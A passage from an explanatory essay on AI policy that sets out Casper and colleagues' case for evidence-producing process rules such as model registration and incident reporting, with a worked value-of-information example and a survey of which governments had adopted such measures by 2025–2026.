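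Early rules can also lock in mistakes, as American controls on encryption did for years. Developers increasingly improve models after the initial training, partly by letting them use more computing power to work out each answer. A legal threshold based on training, like California's, doesn't count that extra computing. Strict rules based on such a threshold would now rely on a worse measure of danger than legislators had intended. Casper and his colleagues agree that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone rules on what developers may build or release.

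Regulation can also block useful evidence. If a bad test result stops a release, a company has a reason to test less. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design fault could be used against them in court. Keeping a model off the market prevents people from learning how it behaves in use, which tests before release don't reliably predict. These are strong reasons to let companies release products whose failures are small and reversible. They are much weaker for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, because the evidence that the model is dangerous could be the epidemic itself.

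### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They propose 15 process measures that would produce evidence, including registering frontier models, reporting incidents, documenting shutdown procedures and protecting whistleblowers. Courts could also compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. Requiring companies to document dangers would counter legal advice to keep quiet about them.

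Such a rule can be worth having even if it prevents nothing by itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 in 50 and a 90% chance that it is zero. The average is 1 in 500, too low to justify the costly precaution in the table. But if the risk is 1 in 50, the precaution would save an average of $100 billion a year at a cost of $20 billion, a net gain of $80 billion. Learning the actual risk is therefore worth 10% of that, or $8 billion. A reporting rule that cost $200 million would pay for itself if it had more than a 1 in 40 chance of revealing that risk.

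Critics argue that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and his colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. That is a good answer if officials read the information fairly, but even a rule that is easy to comply with can give them powers that they later use for other purposes.

The EU had accepted the idea most fully. By Casper's own count in February 2025, it had adopted nine of the 15 measures and parts of five more. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study and test AI. Only the EU required incident reports, although Brazil's senate had passed a bill to require them. California enacted reporting requirements later that year.

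Trump had accepted the general principle in his first term, when he signed a 2019 law requiring federal agencies to plan how they would gather evidence for their policies. The *Science* paper urged his administration to apply it to AI. At the launch of the Action Plan, he said he wanted rules, "but they have to be smart". However, the plan did not require developers to report anything, and his December order put state disclosure laws under review.

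*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued for more evidence by appealing to the administration's own goals. It praised the plan but predicted that voluntary sharing would become less reliable as companies had more to lose by being open. It recommended that the White House science office prepare a scheme for compulsory testing and information sharing in case the voluntary one failed. It also argued that an AI disaster could set back the American industry as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power, an argument that an official who cares only about growth could accept.

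Researchers were still asking for such rules in 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises where AI researchers agree, calls on policymakers to set up systems for frontier developers to report evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investing in monitoring and evaluation standards, but warns that many preparations may not be ready if human-level AI arrives by 2029, as some company leaders forecast.

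Evidence also has to lead to a decision. In the example above, the $8 billion gain disappears if the government learns that the risk is 1 in 50 and does nothing. The *Science* paper pointed to "if-then" protocols, which governments already use for disasters and in fiscal policy. Officials decide in advance how they will respond to a particular finding, so people can agree on the response even if they disagree about whether the finding will ever appear. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety thresholds work this way, but the American plan doesn't specify a response to a bad result from CAISI's tests.
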